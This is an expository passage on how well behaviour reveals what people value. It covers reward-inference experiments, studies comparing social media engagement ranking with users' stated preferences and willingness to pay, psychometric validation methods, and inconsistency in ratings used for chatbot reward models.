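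People can be shown the true numbers only in an experiment, because in real use the method is supposed to find those numbers. Training people is possible in real use, but its effects didn't carry over reliably to a new task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the delivery game and then had them judge clips from a space game with different rewards. People trained to judge by summed reward still did so in the space game. People trained to judge by regret fit the regret assumption no better than controls did, and they reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. The researchers suspect fatigue. They also tried changing only the question. Instead of asking which path people prefer, they asked a question that encouraged a particular way of judging, and this had significant effects for some assumptions in some settings.

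In these experiments the researchers had taught the reward, so they could check whether an intervention improved its recovery. A company that trains its annotators to judge answers in a certain way cannot check this. It would see the fit improve in both the third and fourth rows.

### A known goal and a wrong idea of the controls

People can also know what they want but be wrong about how to get it. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied this with Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Their method assumes that a player chooses actions that would work well if the game's physics were as she imagines. It takes her goal as given and searches for the imagined physics that would make her actions most probable.

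Reddy and colleagues used nine landing sites, so that one set of beliefs had to account for attempts to reach all of them. If the flags were always in the same place, any sequence of button presses would fit the belief that every button takes the player straight there.

Twelve people played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in varying order, after a short practice. They often crashed when unassisted. The method inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did, which fits the researchers' impression that players underestimated gravity. The assistance used this inferred model of the game to predict where a player expected each button to take the craft, then chose the action that would bring it closest to there. With assistance, players landed much more often and crashed much less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended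 actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The result shows that the model was useful, but it is weaker evidence that the players held those beliefs, because nobody could compare the inferred physics with what the players actually believed. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30 percent, which might help players whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues mention another possibility: players may know the real physics but plan with something simpler because they can't plan with the real physics quickly enough. A comparison with assistance that slowed the craft without using the inferred beliefs would have helped distinguish these explanations.

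The study also did not infer the players' goal, since the method started from it. Reddy and colleagues tested reward recovery only with simulated users who had the wrong idea of what their buttons did. Standard IRL failed to learn accurate rewards from these users. IRL succeeded when it first learned their beliefs from tasks with known goals. Learning beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. The experiment with players supports the claim that people can act on a wrong model of the controls, but the paper does not test on those same people whether correcting for the wrong model can recover the reward, which only the simulations support.

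### What a failure or a success licenses

A method that fails to recover a known reward has failed in that setting, however well it predicts behavior. It is harder to say why it failed. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, points out that experiments also rest on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the pay is adequate and the instructions are clear. If a prediction fails, one of these may be false instead of the theory. Cason and Plott's result with the $2 card therefore doesn't refute the theory that people prefer more money, but it does show that a price shouldn't be read as a valuation without checking that people understood the question.

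Anyone planning to use a method on ordinary people should be slow to blame its failures on confused participants. Knox and colleagues could discard the answers of people who preferred hitting a sheep, because they had set the value of hitting one at −50. An analyst who doesn't know the reward can't safely do that, since a person who picks a seemingly absurd option may be confused or may want it. If a method works only after researchers remove confused participants, its error rate in use will include its errors on people like them.

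A success shows only that the method can recover a reward of that form, in that task, from people who plan as those people did. Even changing the setting from a delivery van to a spaceship removed the effect of the regret training. To apply the result to another setting, the analyst has to assume that people make the same kind of errors there, which is the assumption about the planner that the experiment was supposed to test.

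The woman at the lunch counter halves the value of any reward that doesn't come at once. Suppose an experimenter offers her $6 for choosing a cake token or $10 for choosing a salad token, paid in cash at the end of the session. Since both payments are delayed, she halves both and still takes the salad token. A method that ignores present bias therefore recovers the correct order and passes the test. The same method gets her preference backwards at the real counter, where only the salad's reward is delayed.

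The experimenter could make the test more realistic by paying for the cake token today and the salad token next month, but the true reward would then be open to dispute. If the participant takes the $6, she may be impatient against her own interest, or she may need the money today. The experimenter would need a normative assumption about delay to call $10 the better choice. Paying people therefore establishes the true reward most securely in situations where they have the least reason to disagree about it.

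### Points in a game and values in a life

A worker who has learned that a sheep costs 50 dollars has learned a rule that he can forget when the session ends. He hasn't built his life around it or reconsidered it. He may not even want the points. An experimenter who teaches a scoring rule relies on participants to adopt the assigned goal, and someone who cares more about finishing quickly has a different goal.

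The instructions also remove much of what makes real values hard to infer, because they list everything that matters and give each item a number on the same scale. The driver has no table listing how many minutes a view of the river is worth, and she may never have decided. Recovering a number from people who were taught one doesn't show what a method will do with people who have none. It will usually return a number anyway, because it can't produce any other kind of output.

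Payment may also change how people decide. Larger stakes can make them concentrate and choose less carelessly, so a well-paid experiment may overestimate β, the reliability of choice, for everyday decisions such as what to have for lunch. Higher pay does little to help a person who misunderstands the task but is sure she understands it. Generous pay can therefore reduce random errors while leaving systematic ones, which do more damage to an inferred reward.

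These objections limit what a success can show, but an experiment with a known reward is still the only direct way to measure how far an inferred reward is from the true one. The other usual checks compare the inferred reward with something that may be wrong in the same direction. An experiment with a known reward can also expose failures that a check of fit would miss. For example, training in summed reward improved the fit but made recovery of the true reward worse.

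Researchers can also build more of the difficulty of inferring rewards into the experiment. They could teach a driver in a simulator that each minute costs her a fixed sum and that the river is worth nothing, pay her by those rules, and falsely tell her that roadworks have closed a lane of the highway. If the method then estimates that she values the river at seventeen minutes of her time, it is wrong by seventeen minutes. Researchers couldn't measure this error on her real commute, because nobody knows what the river is worth to her there.

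## How far does social media engagement diverge from what users value?

Social media companies infer what users want from their behavior, on a far larger scale than any laboratory. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) cites an estimate that more than five billion people use social media, for over two hours a day on average. Feeds choose posts largely by predicting what each user will do with them. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply, retweet, watch a video or linger on a tweet for two minutes. The score based on these predictions works like an inferred reward for each post.

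The method succeeds by behavioral standards, since Twitter's internal experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with one that shows the newest tweets first. Nobody knows a user's true reward, but researchers can compare her behavior with other evidence, such as what she says about individual posts, what she would pay to use an app less, and whether she would rather the app didn't exist.

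### Tweets people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared two timelines for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. While hiding the page from the user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking system would have shown. At the same moment, the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then read both sets, mixed in random order, and reported the emotions they saw in each tweet, the emotions they felt on reading it, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

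The table gives the difference between the engagement-based timeline and the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological tweets' ratings.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Tweets in the engagement-based timeline were also 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility between political sides. They made readers feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking system to make people happier and less angry, since companies want users to come back.

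The third row compares engagement with stated preference most directly, and the results are mixed. Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking system chose, but they liked its political choices less than the political tweets in the chronological timeline. Neither difference is large. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random political tweet from the engagement-based timeline would rate below a random one from the chronological timeline about 55 percent of the time. The small overall gain is surprising because the ranking system had a long record of behavior to work from, while the chronological timeline only sorted tweets by time. However, the chronological timeline had the advantage of drawing only on accounts the user had chosen to follow.

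Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten highest. This timeline had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, less partisanship and less political hostility than the engagement-based one. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility toward the user's own side fell while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same, so people who choose deliberately may still see as many attacks on their opponents.

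This was an exploratory analysis with a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement system had picked. A platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that users would accept. Many tweets tied because only three scores were possible. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side did not increase. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The engagement system had probably influenced even the chronological timeline over the years, because people tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds.

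### Values and replies

A user's opinion of a single tweet may be a poor guide to what matters to her in general. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about these broader values. The survey, conducted in September and October 2024, covered 19 basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition and security. A language model trained on human ratings identified which of these values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in X's algorithmically ranked "For You" feed.

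Agreement was measured by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank the values in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Users' own values correlated at 0.302 with those expressed by the accounts they followed, so people had mostly chosen accounts that matched what they said they cared about. But users' values correlated at −0.150 with the values the feed promoted. The feed favored posts about following rules, security and tradition over posts about caring and dependability.

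Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what users did with posts over the next 24 hours.

| Rank correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the feed promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Likes and reposts match people's stated values fairly well, but replies hardly match them at all. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the recorded actions, but X's published code had weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If a system counted each reply as 27 and every other action as 1, replies would carry about two thirds of the total weight. Someone who argues with posts she dislikes would then see more of them.

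This account is plausible but unproven. The data on personal engagement contain 961 actions by 149 people, so the correlations for replies may be based on as few as 65 replies. Nobody changed the weight on replies to test the effect on the feed, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Their replication again found a negative correlation between promoted and personal values for Democrats (−0.199), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.037). Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an announcement of the work, overstates the findings in reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since the results for likes and reposts show the opposite.

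X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave the explanation some support. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said that angry replies had caused people to see more posts of that kind. He added that X had recently given its reply predictor a fifteenfold boost for friends' posts, which had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. No outside researcher has confirmed that figure.

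An angry reply can still reveal what a person values. A woman may answer a cruel post because she cares about kindness. Inferring that she wants more cruelty would be wrong in the same way as inferring that the driver who avoids imaginary roadworks loves the river. An analyst with a better account of why people reply could learn about her values from the same behavior.

Readers may also want posts that don't express their own values. A nurse who ranks caring first might open X for jokes about football, so a negative correlation between her values and those expressed in her feed wouldn't mean that the feed was wrong for her. Researchers would have to ask her about the posts themselves to find that out, as Milli and colleagues did.

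### Longer sessions, less value

Most of what people do on a feed is scroll, and the length of a session can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' welfare. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a simple model. A company might hope that session length is a safer guide than replies because people can leave when they have had enough, but they may keep scrolling when they would rather stop. In the paper's example, a party host sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

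The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. Each post tempts the impulsive self with probability p, and the user then moves on to the next post without thinking about whether to leave. The considered self gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough. After each post, this happens with probability 1 − q, and later posts are worth nothing to it. For every post she views, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing.

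On average, the considered self wants 1/(1 − q) posts. After that, the user sees another p/(1 − p) posts before one fails to hook her and she can leave. Her expected session length T and considered utility S are therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p).

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so she wants ten posts and gains 1 from each. The third column below shows what happens as the company finds posts that make it harder to stop scrolling but are no more valuable. In the last column, the more compelling posts are also somewhat more valuable, with v = 2 + 0.4p.

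| Chance that a post hooks her (p) | Session length | Considered utility, same value per post | Considered utility, value rises with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 | 4.6 |

In the third column, every increase in engagement leaves the user worse off. If p rises to 0.92, she can expect to lose 1.5 by opening the app, so she stops using it. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. In the last column, making posts more compelling helps her up to a point and then harms her, so a rule that treats more engagement as always good or always bad would be wrong.

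A session of 19 posts could also come from someone who wants to read 19 posts and isn't hooked by any of them. Her utility would be 19 instead of 1. A company that records only session lengths would see the same average for both women. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that in-session behavior alone can't distinguish the two cases.

The model doesn't show how many real sessions are of either kind. It also assumes that the considered self's utility is the one that counts, which is the kind of normative assumption an analyst needs to call the cake a mistake. In the model, the considered self decides whether to open the app, so a visit shows that she expects to gain something, though not how much. Whether people come back might therefore be better evidence of what they value than how long they stay.

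### Paying to use it less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment that let some phone users restrict their own future use, much as a woman at the lunch counter who foresaw her own weakness would pay to have the staff refuse her cake. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set daily time limits that took effect the next day. Once someone reached an app's limit, that app closed, and in most cases they couldn't override it immediately.

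Setting limits was optional and earned participants nothing, but 78 percent of this group set limits that constrained them and kept using them through the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, the group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on these apps than the control group, or 16 percent less. Participants would give up $4.20 on average for three weeks' access to the limits. These results are hard to explain if people were already spending only as much time on the apps as they wanted.

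A second treatment, also assigned at random, paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less during those weeks, 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. The lasting effect suggests that part of the original use was habit.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. They observed a reduction of 22 minutes from the time limits. The rest comes from a model in which each day's overuse strengthens the habit and raises later use. The model assumes, among other things, that demand changes linearly with price and that habits fade at a constant rate. The researchers consider their main estimate conservative because most alternative assumptions produce a larger one.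 However, their surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched their stated ideal, and the researchers expect the limits would have had less effect without this encouragement.

It also matters that Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as using more than one would have chosen in advance. This definition gives a plan made the evening before priority over the choice made at noon. Some people pay to limit their own later use, which is some evidence for that priority.

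Participants also vary widely around the average. According to the model, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A company that tried to correct its engagement data by discounting everyone's time by 31 percent would therefore misjudge many of its users.

Cutting back had modest benefits. The paid group scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, mostly because they could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant. The group with time limits gained 0.04, which was not significant either. In an earlier experiment that Allcott and Gentzkow published with Luca Braghieri and Sarah Eichmeyer in 2020, people paid to deactivate Facebook for four weeks also gained 0.09 on a well-being index.

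Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the benefit people get beyond what they pay. Someone can use an app for an hour too long each day and still be much better off with it than without it, so evidence of overuse doesn't show that the rest of their use is worthless.

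### Using an app one would rather not exist

Estimates of consumer surplus also depend on behavior. They usually start from the amount of money that would persuade a person to give up an app while everyone else keeps it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that this overlooks an important harm that the app does to people who don't use it. If a student quits TikTok while her friends stay, she may lose touch with what they are talking about, so part of what she would demand for quitting is compensation for being left out.

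In experiments with American college students, with real payments at stake, researchers found that TikTok and Instagram had positive value by the standard measure but negative value after accounting for the cost to non-users. Their later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), describes a "product market trap" as a situation in which many people feel pressure to use a product because others do, though they would prefer it didn't exist.

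According to an online summary of an early draft of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a typical student would have needed to be paid $59 to deactivate TikTok while others kept using it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone deactivate it, themselves included. Being off TikTok while others used it was therefore $87 worse for that student than being off it along with everyone else. For Instagram, the corresponding amounts were $47 and $10. The draft reported that 64 percent of active TikTok users and 48 percent of active Instagram users would have been better off without the product. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a newsletter article about the 2024 version, gives 60 and 46 percent, so the exact shares are less certain than the general pattern.

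These students make a sensible choice given what others are doing, and need not be impulsive, misinformed or stuck in a habit. They are like Sen's prisoners, who each confess although both would rather that neither did. IRL with a perfect model of their planning would correctly infer that each student prefers staying on TikTok to being the only one who leaves. It could not show whether she prefers a world with TikTok to one without it, because she never faces that choice. This also weakens the suggestion that a return visit shows that an app is good for the user, since the visit shows only that she expects to be better off than if she alone stayed away.

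The evidence comes from college students, who probably care more than most people about what their classmates are watching. It also concerns whole platforms. A student who wishes nobody had TikTok might still think its feed recommends videos for her very well.

### Ranking by what people say

If engagement is a poor guide, a company can ask people what they want and rank posts by their answers. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they wanted to want. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more. When the recommendations were based on their ideal preferences, they felt their time was better spent, were willing to pay more for the service and were more inclined to use it again.

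Immediate choices and self-reported enjoyment favored one kind of recommendation, while willingness to pay favored the other. So the results don't divide neatly into what people do and what they say. An analyst who measured only choice and enjoyment would have picked the recommendations that left people feeling worse off.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses people's values directly, ranking feeds by the Schwartz values that posts express. The resulting feeds differ substantially from engagement-based ones, but a randomly ordered feed would differ too, so the difference alone doesn't show that ranking by values serves people better. A match between the feed and a user's stated values would also be weak evidence, because the method uses those values to build the feed. To show a benefit, researchers need to measure something the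 ranking didn't use, such as whether users still prefer the feed after a month or would pay to keep it.

The team that studied X has also released a browser extension that reorders users' feeds by the values they state. Stanford HAI's announcement reports no test of whether the extension leaves people better off, and in it Epstein warns that the extension could produce feeds that merely echo personal tastes.

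Companies already use stated preferences to some extent. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms who agreed that many companies predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in their rankings. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to stay with a platform. Rankings still rely mainly on engagement, partly because companies have far more clicks than survey answers and partly because they earn more from advertising when users spend more time on the platform.

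### How far to trust the surveys

When engagement and surveys disagree, at least one of them mismeasures what people value, but the disagreement doesn't show which. People may give survey answers that make them look good. A user might tell a researcher that she doesn't want angry political tweets, but enjoy them in private. Milli and colleagues can't rule this out as part of the reason users gave lower ratings to political tweets from the engagement-based timeline.

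Wanting to look good is unlikely to fully explain these results. People who wanted only to look good would presumably have rejected hostility toward their opponents too, and they didn't. That motive also wouldn't easily explain why Allcott's participants continued for twelve weeks to use limits that shut them out of their apps. Some may have set limits at first to please the researchers, but they had to live with them every day, and participants were also willing to give up money for them.

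Ranking by stated preference could also fill feeds with agreeable content. The third timeline in Milli's study gives some reason to worry about this, since it removed tweets from the other political side. Milli and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group and ranking by engagement increased it. Epstein told 404 Media that a future of "value echo chambers" would be "very scary", though he guessed that many people do care about seeing diverse content.

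Yet this objection doesn't show that the surveys are inaccurate. If a user sincerely wants fewer posts from her opponents, a feed that shows her fewer reflects her preference accurately, even though it may be bad for public debate. That harm is a reason to limit how far a company should satisfy people's preferences, but it isn't evidence that engagement measures those preferences better than surveys do.

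Defenders of engagement can also argue, with good reason, that people wouldn't keep coming back for years to something that did them no good. In the survey that opened the Allcott experiment, about 42 percent of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and only 19 percent thought their phones made their lives worse. Milli's participants slightly preferred the engagement-based timeline overall. But total use still isn't a measure of value, because the same people can benefit from an app, use it more than they planned to and, if they are students with friends on TikTok, wish that nobody had it.

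Another weakness of surveys is that feeds may influence people's answers, just as they may influence clicks. A randomized experiment on X, described in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that the opinions people report can depend on the feed they read.

The surveys also measure different things: whether a user wants more tweets like the one shown, whether caring matters more to her than tradition, how long she would ideally spend on her phone, and how happy she has been lately. Her honest answers could support different feeds. The people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to cut back used social media for almost an hour a day less and found it easier to concentrate, but were not measurably happier. To judge whether that hour of social media was worthwhile, a designer must first decide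 which of these answers to count.

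## Can several imperfect measures together show what is being measured?

Clicks, survey answers and willingness to pay can each mislead a designer who wants to know what users value, and none is reliable enough to be the standard for the others. Psychologists have the same problem with attributes such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. In the 1950s, they worked out how to support a claim about such an attribute using several measures, any of which may be wrong.

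### Validation without a gold standard

Researchers can easily check a measure against one they already trust. For example, a multiple-choice spelling test works if its scores match those from dictation. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, considered what to do when no such standard exists. They called the unobserved attribute a test is meant to measure a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which the test captures that construct. It depends on whether scores relate to other things as a theory of the construct predicts.

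In one example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. If the claim is only that the test predicts sweating, that correlation is enough evidence. If the claim is that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic could object that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students might also sweat over a failed exam. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add results that ambition could not explain. Students with high scores strike their fraternity brothers as tense (a correlation of 0.45) and think less clearly under painful electric shocks (0.55). Patients diagnosed with anxiety have the highest average score of four groups. The scores are almost unrelated to social class and career aims, which a test of ambition should reflect.

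Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relations a nomological network. Successful predictions about very different things are stronger evidence than predictions about similar ones, because a rival explanation is unlikely to account for all of them. If the driver takes the river road for the view, she should take it less often in December, when she drives in the dark, and she might also walk by the river on Sundays. Neither follows if she is avoiding roadworks. An analyst would therefore learn more from one week of trips in the dark than from another month of daylight trips.

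Failed predictions are harder to interpret. If the driver still takes the river road after dark, the analyst may be wrong about why she takes it, or wrong to assume that people who like a view don't bother with it at night. The test may also be a bad one because the bank has streetlights. Cronbach and Meehl allow the analyst to revise the theory, but he must then test the new version on new data.

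People can come to trust a measure more than the one that first supported it. They accepted thermometers because mercury rose when things felt hot, and now they trust thermometers more than their sense of touch. An inferred reward might likewise match surveys at first and later prove more reliable than they are. But physicists also had a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands, and nobody has a comparably good theory of how values produce clicks.

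Construct validation also requires people to accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist counts only assault as aggression and another includes hidden hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggression may convince the first that it doesn't. Analysts have the same problem when they disagree about which of the lunch-goer's choices is the mistake.

### Separating a value from the method

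Some people click on almost everything, and some tick "strongly agree" for almost any statement. Their scores reflect the measurement method as well as the trait being measured. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske proposed separating the two by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

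Suppose a platform wants to know how much each user values learning and political news. It measures each using her clicks, a survey, and the feed settings she has deliberately changed. This gives six scores per user and, across users, fifteen correlations between pairs of scores. The table gives invented results for two platforms. For simplicity, the correlations between methods are the same for learning as for political news.

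| Scores compared | First platform | Second platform |
|---|---|---|
| Same value: clicks and survey | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Same value: clicks and settings | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Same value: survey and settings | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Different values, both from clicks | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Different values, both from the survey | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Different values, both from settings | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Different values, different methods | 0.08 to 0.11 | 0.02 |

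On the first platform, users who click on educational posts also tend to say they want to learn and to have turned up the learning setting. Campbell and Fiske call such agreement convergent validity. These correlations are higher than any between a measure of learning and a measure of political news, which is evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that the scores distinguish one value from the other.

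On the second platform, how often a user clicks on political posts is the best predictor of how often she clicks on educational ones. Her click scores mostly measure how much she clicks overall. A system that treated them as values would rate heavy users as caring deeply about everything. Yet with enough users, even a correlation of 0.12 between clicks and survey answers is statistically significant. A company that published only that result could claim that its two measures of learning agree.

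Campbell and Fiske require the correlations for the same value to be clearly above zero and higher than those in the last row. They also require these correlations to be higher than those between different values measured by the same method, a test the second platform fails badly. A further requirement, that the values relate to one another in the same pattern under every method, can be checked only with at least three values.

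Real data often look like the second platform's. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same traits. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. Children who liked a classmate probably rated her highly on everything. Researchers, including Marsh et al., still use and extend the matrix, and they still find it hard to separate an attribute from the method of measuring it.

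Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale. Agreement between methods shows reliability when the methods are very similar and validity when they are very different. By that standard, using this month's clicks to predict next month's clicks mainly tests reliability.

### Errors that several methods share

Suppose the driver takes the river road, says in a survey that she prefers it, and sets her navigation app to avoid the highway. Three quite different methods agree, but all three are wrong about which road she would choose if she knew the roadworks were over, because each depends on her false belief that they are still going on.

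Moods and social norms can also affect several methods. Someone might fill in a survey and change her feed settings on the same evening, while she is miserable after an election. Or she might favor educational posts in both her survey answers and her settings because she thinks serious people ought to want them.

The matrix can expose some of these errors. If users want to look serious about everything, their survey answers and settings will rise together for both learning and political news. This will also raise the correlations between different values, so a platform that compares the rows of the table will see that something other than the values connects the methods. But if users think only learning makes them look good, the correlation between survey and settings may rise for learning alone, which is the same pattern that real differences in how much people value learning would produce.

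An error that all users make to the same degree may not show up in the correlations between measures, because correlations describe differences between people. If everyone wrongly believes that a certain political site is accurate, those who care most about political news may still click on it most, ask for it in surveys and choose settings that show them more of it. The matrix would look excellent even though the platform would be sending false news to the people who most want to be informed.

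Measuring more users would not correct any of these errors. The platform could measure the same users on different days to reduce the effect of moods, and use choices that require them to give something up to reduce the effect of wanting to look good. To deal with ignorance, it would have to tell users the relevant facts and measure again, but someone would first have to notice that the users have the facts wrong.

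### Correlation and cause

The first platform's matrix also would not show that valuing learning makes people click. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations establish neither condition. The users who score highly for learning might mostly be teachers, who read educational posts for work, change their settings to find them and say they love to learn. They might stop doing all this when they retire.

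If a person has no settled ranking until someone asks for one, as seems true of the student who chose one bet but bid more for the other, no measure of that ranking can meet the first condition. The second condition calls for an experiment, and the outcome-devaluation test on rats came close to being one because it changed what the food was worth to them.

Changing what a person values is harder, but a platform can change what a click gets her. It could replace some of its educational posts with equally catchy ones that teach nothing. If users with high scores for learning soon stopped clicking on the replacements while other users carried on, that would be evidence that the high scorers had clicked because they wanted to learn. Cronbach and Meehl also favored such tests. They thought measuring people again after an experimental change was more informative than doing so after time had simply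 passed.

Correlations across many users are also weak evidence about any one of them. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that models of differences between people don't support causal conclusions about an individual. Users who care about learning may click on more educational posts than others. But each of them may click on fewer in the weeks when she cares most, because she is reading a book instead. To serve one person well, an AI system would need evidence about how her own behavior changes.

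### Do consistent answers show a value?

Reward models for chatbots depend on ratings, and most people rate each answer only once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that researchers should find out whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They divide ratings into four kinds.

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference but must answer anyway.
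- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever she happens to notice.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the procedure, such as a rater who hasn't read the answer.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, though it may still be unsettled.

They propose to distinguish these by asking again. A rater with a genuine preference should give a similar rating later, when the wording changes, and when two answers appear in the opposite order. Her ratings of related items should also be consistent with each other. Changes over time suggest a non-attitude, sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference, and sensitivity to order suggests that the rater is settling for an easy answer.

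Ghafouri and colleagues applied the tests of time and wording to PRISM, an existing collection of people's scores for chatbot responses. They found 44 cases where someone had scored the identical response to the identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to a chatbot that answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed preferences, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54. A rater could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

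All 44 cases failed the same test, so the test couldn't sort them into kinds. The researchers sorted them, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. The cases also don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings. Even how common inconsistency is in PRISM is unclear, because the paper reports two rates at the same similarity threshold, 20 percent of 683 pairs in the main text and 55 percent of 43,933 pairs in an appendix.

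The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100, and deliberately included many borderline requests. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests, and a single researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. In 16.7 percent of cases, a person's scores for two equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help in making a nuclear reactor unsafe. However, the average scores for those two requests were 80 and 65, so the raters as a group may have seen a difference that the researcher did not.

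The paper claims that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. For this analysis, the researchers measured inconsistency in another way. They calculated the variance of each person's ratings within each theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and divided it by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings picked at random. They then kept the half of the raters with the lowest ratios, repeatedly drew samples of five, and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the line between harmless and harmful.

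An appendix reports that removing the less consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11 percent. Keeping only that half changed 11 verdicts. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7 percent, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons, although only the first removes inconsistent raters.

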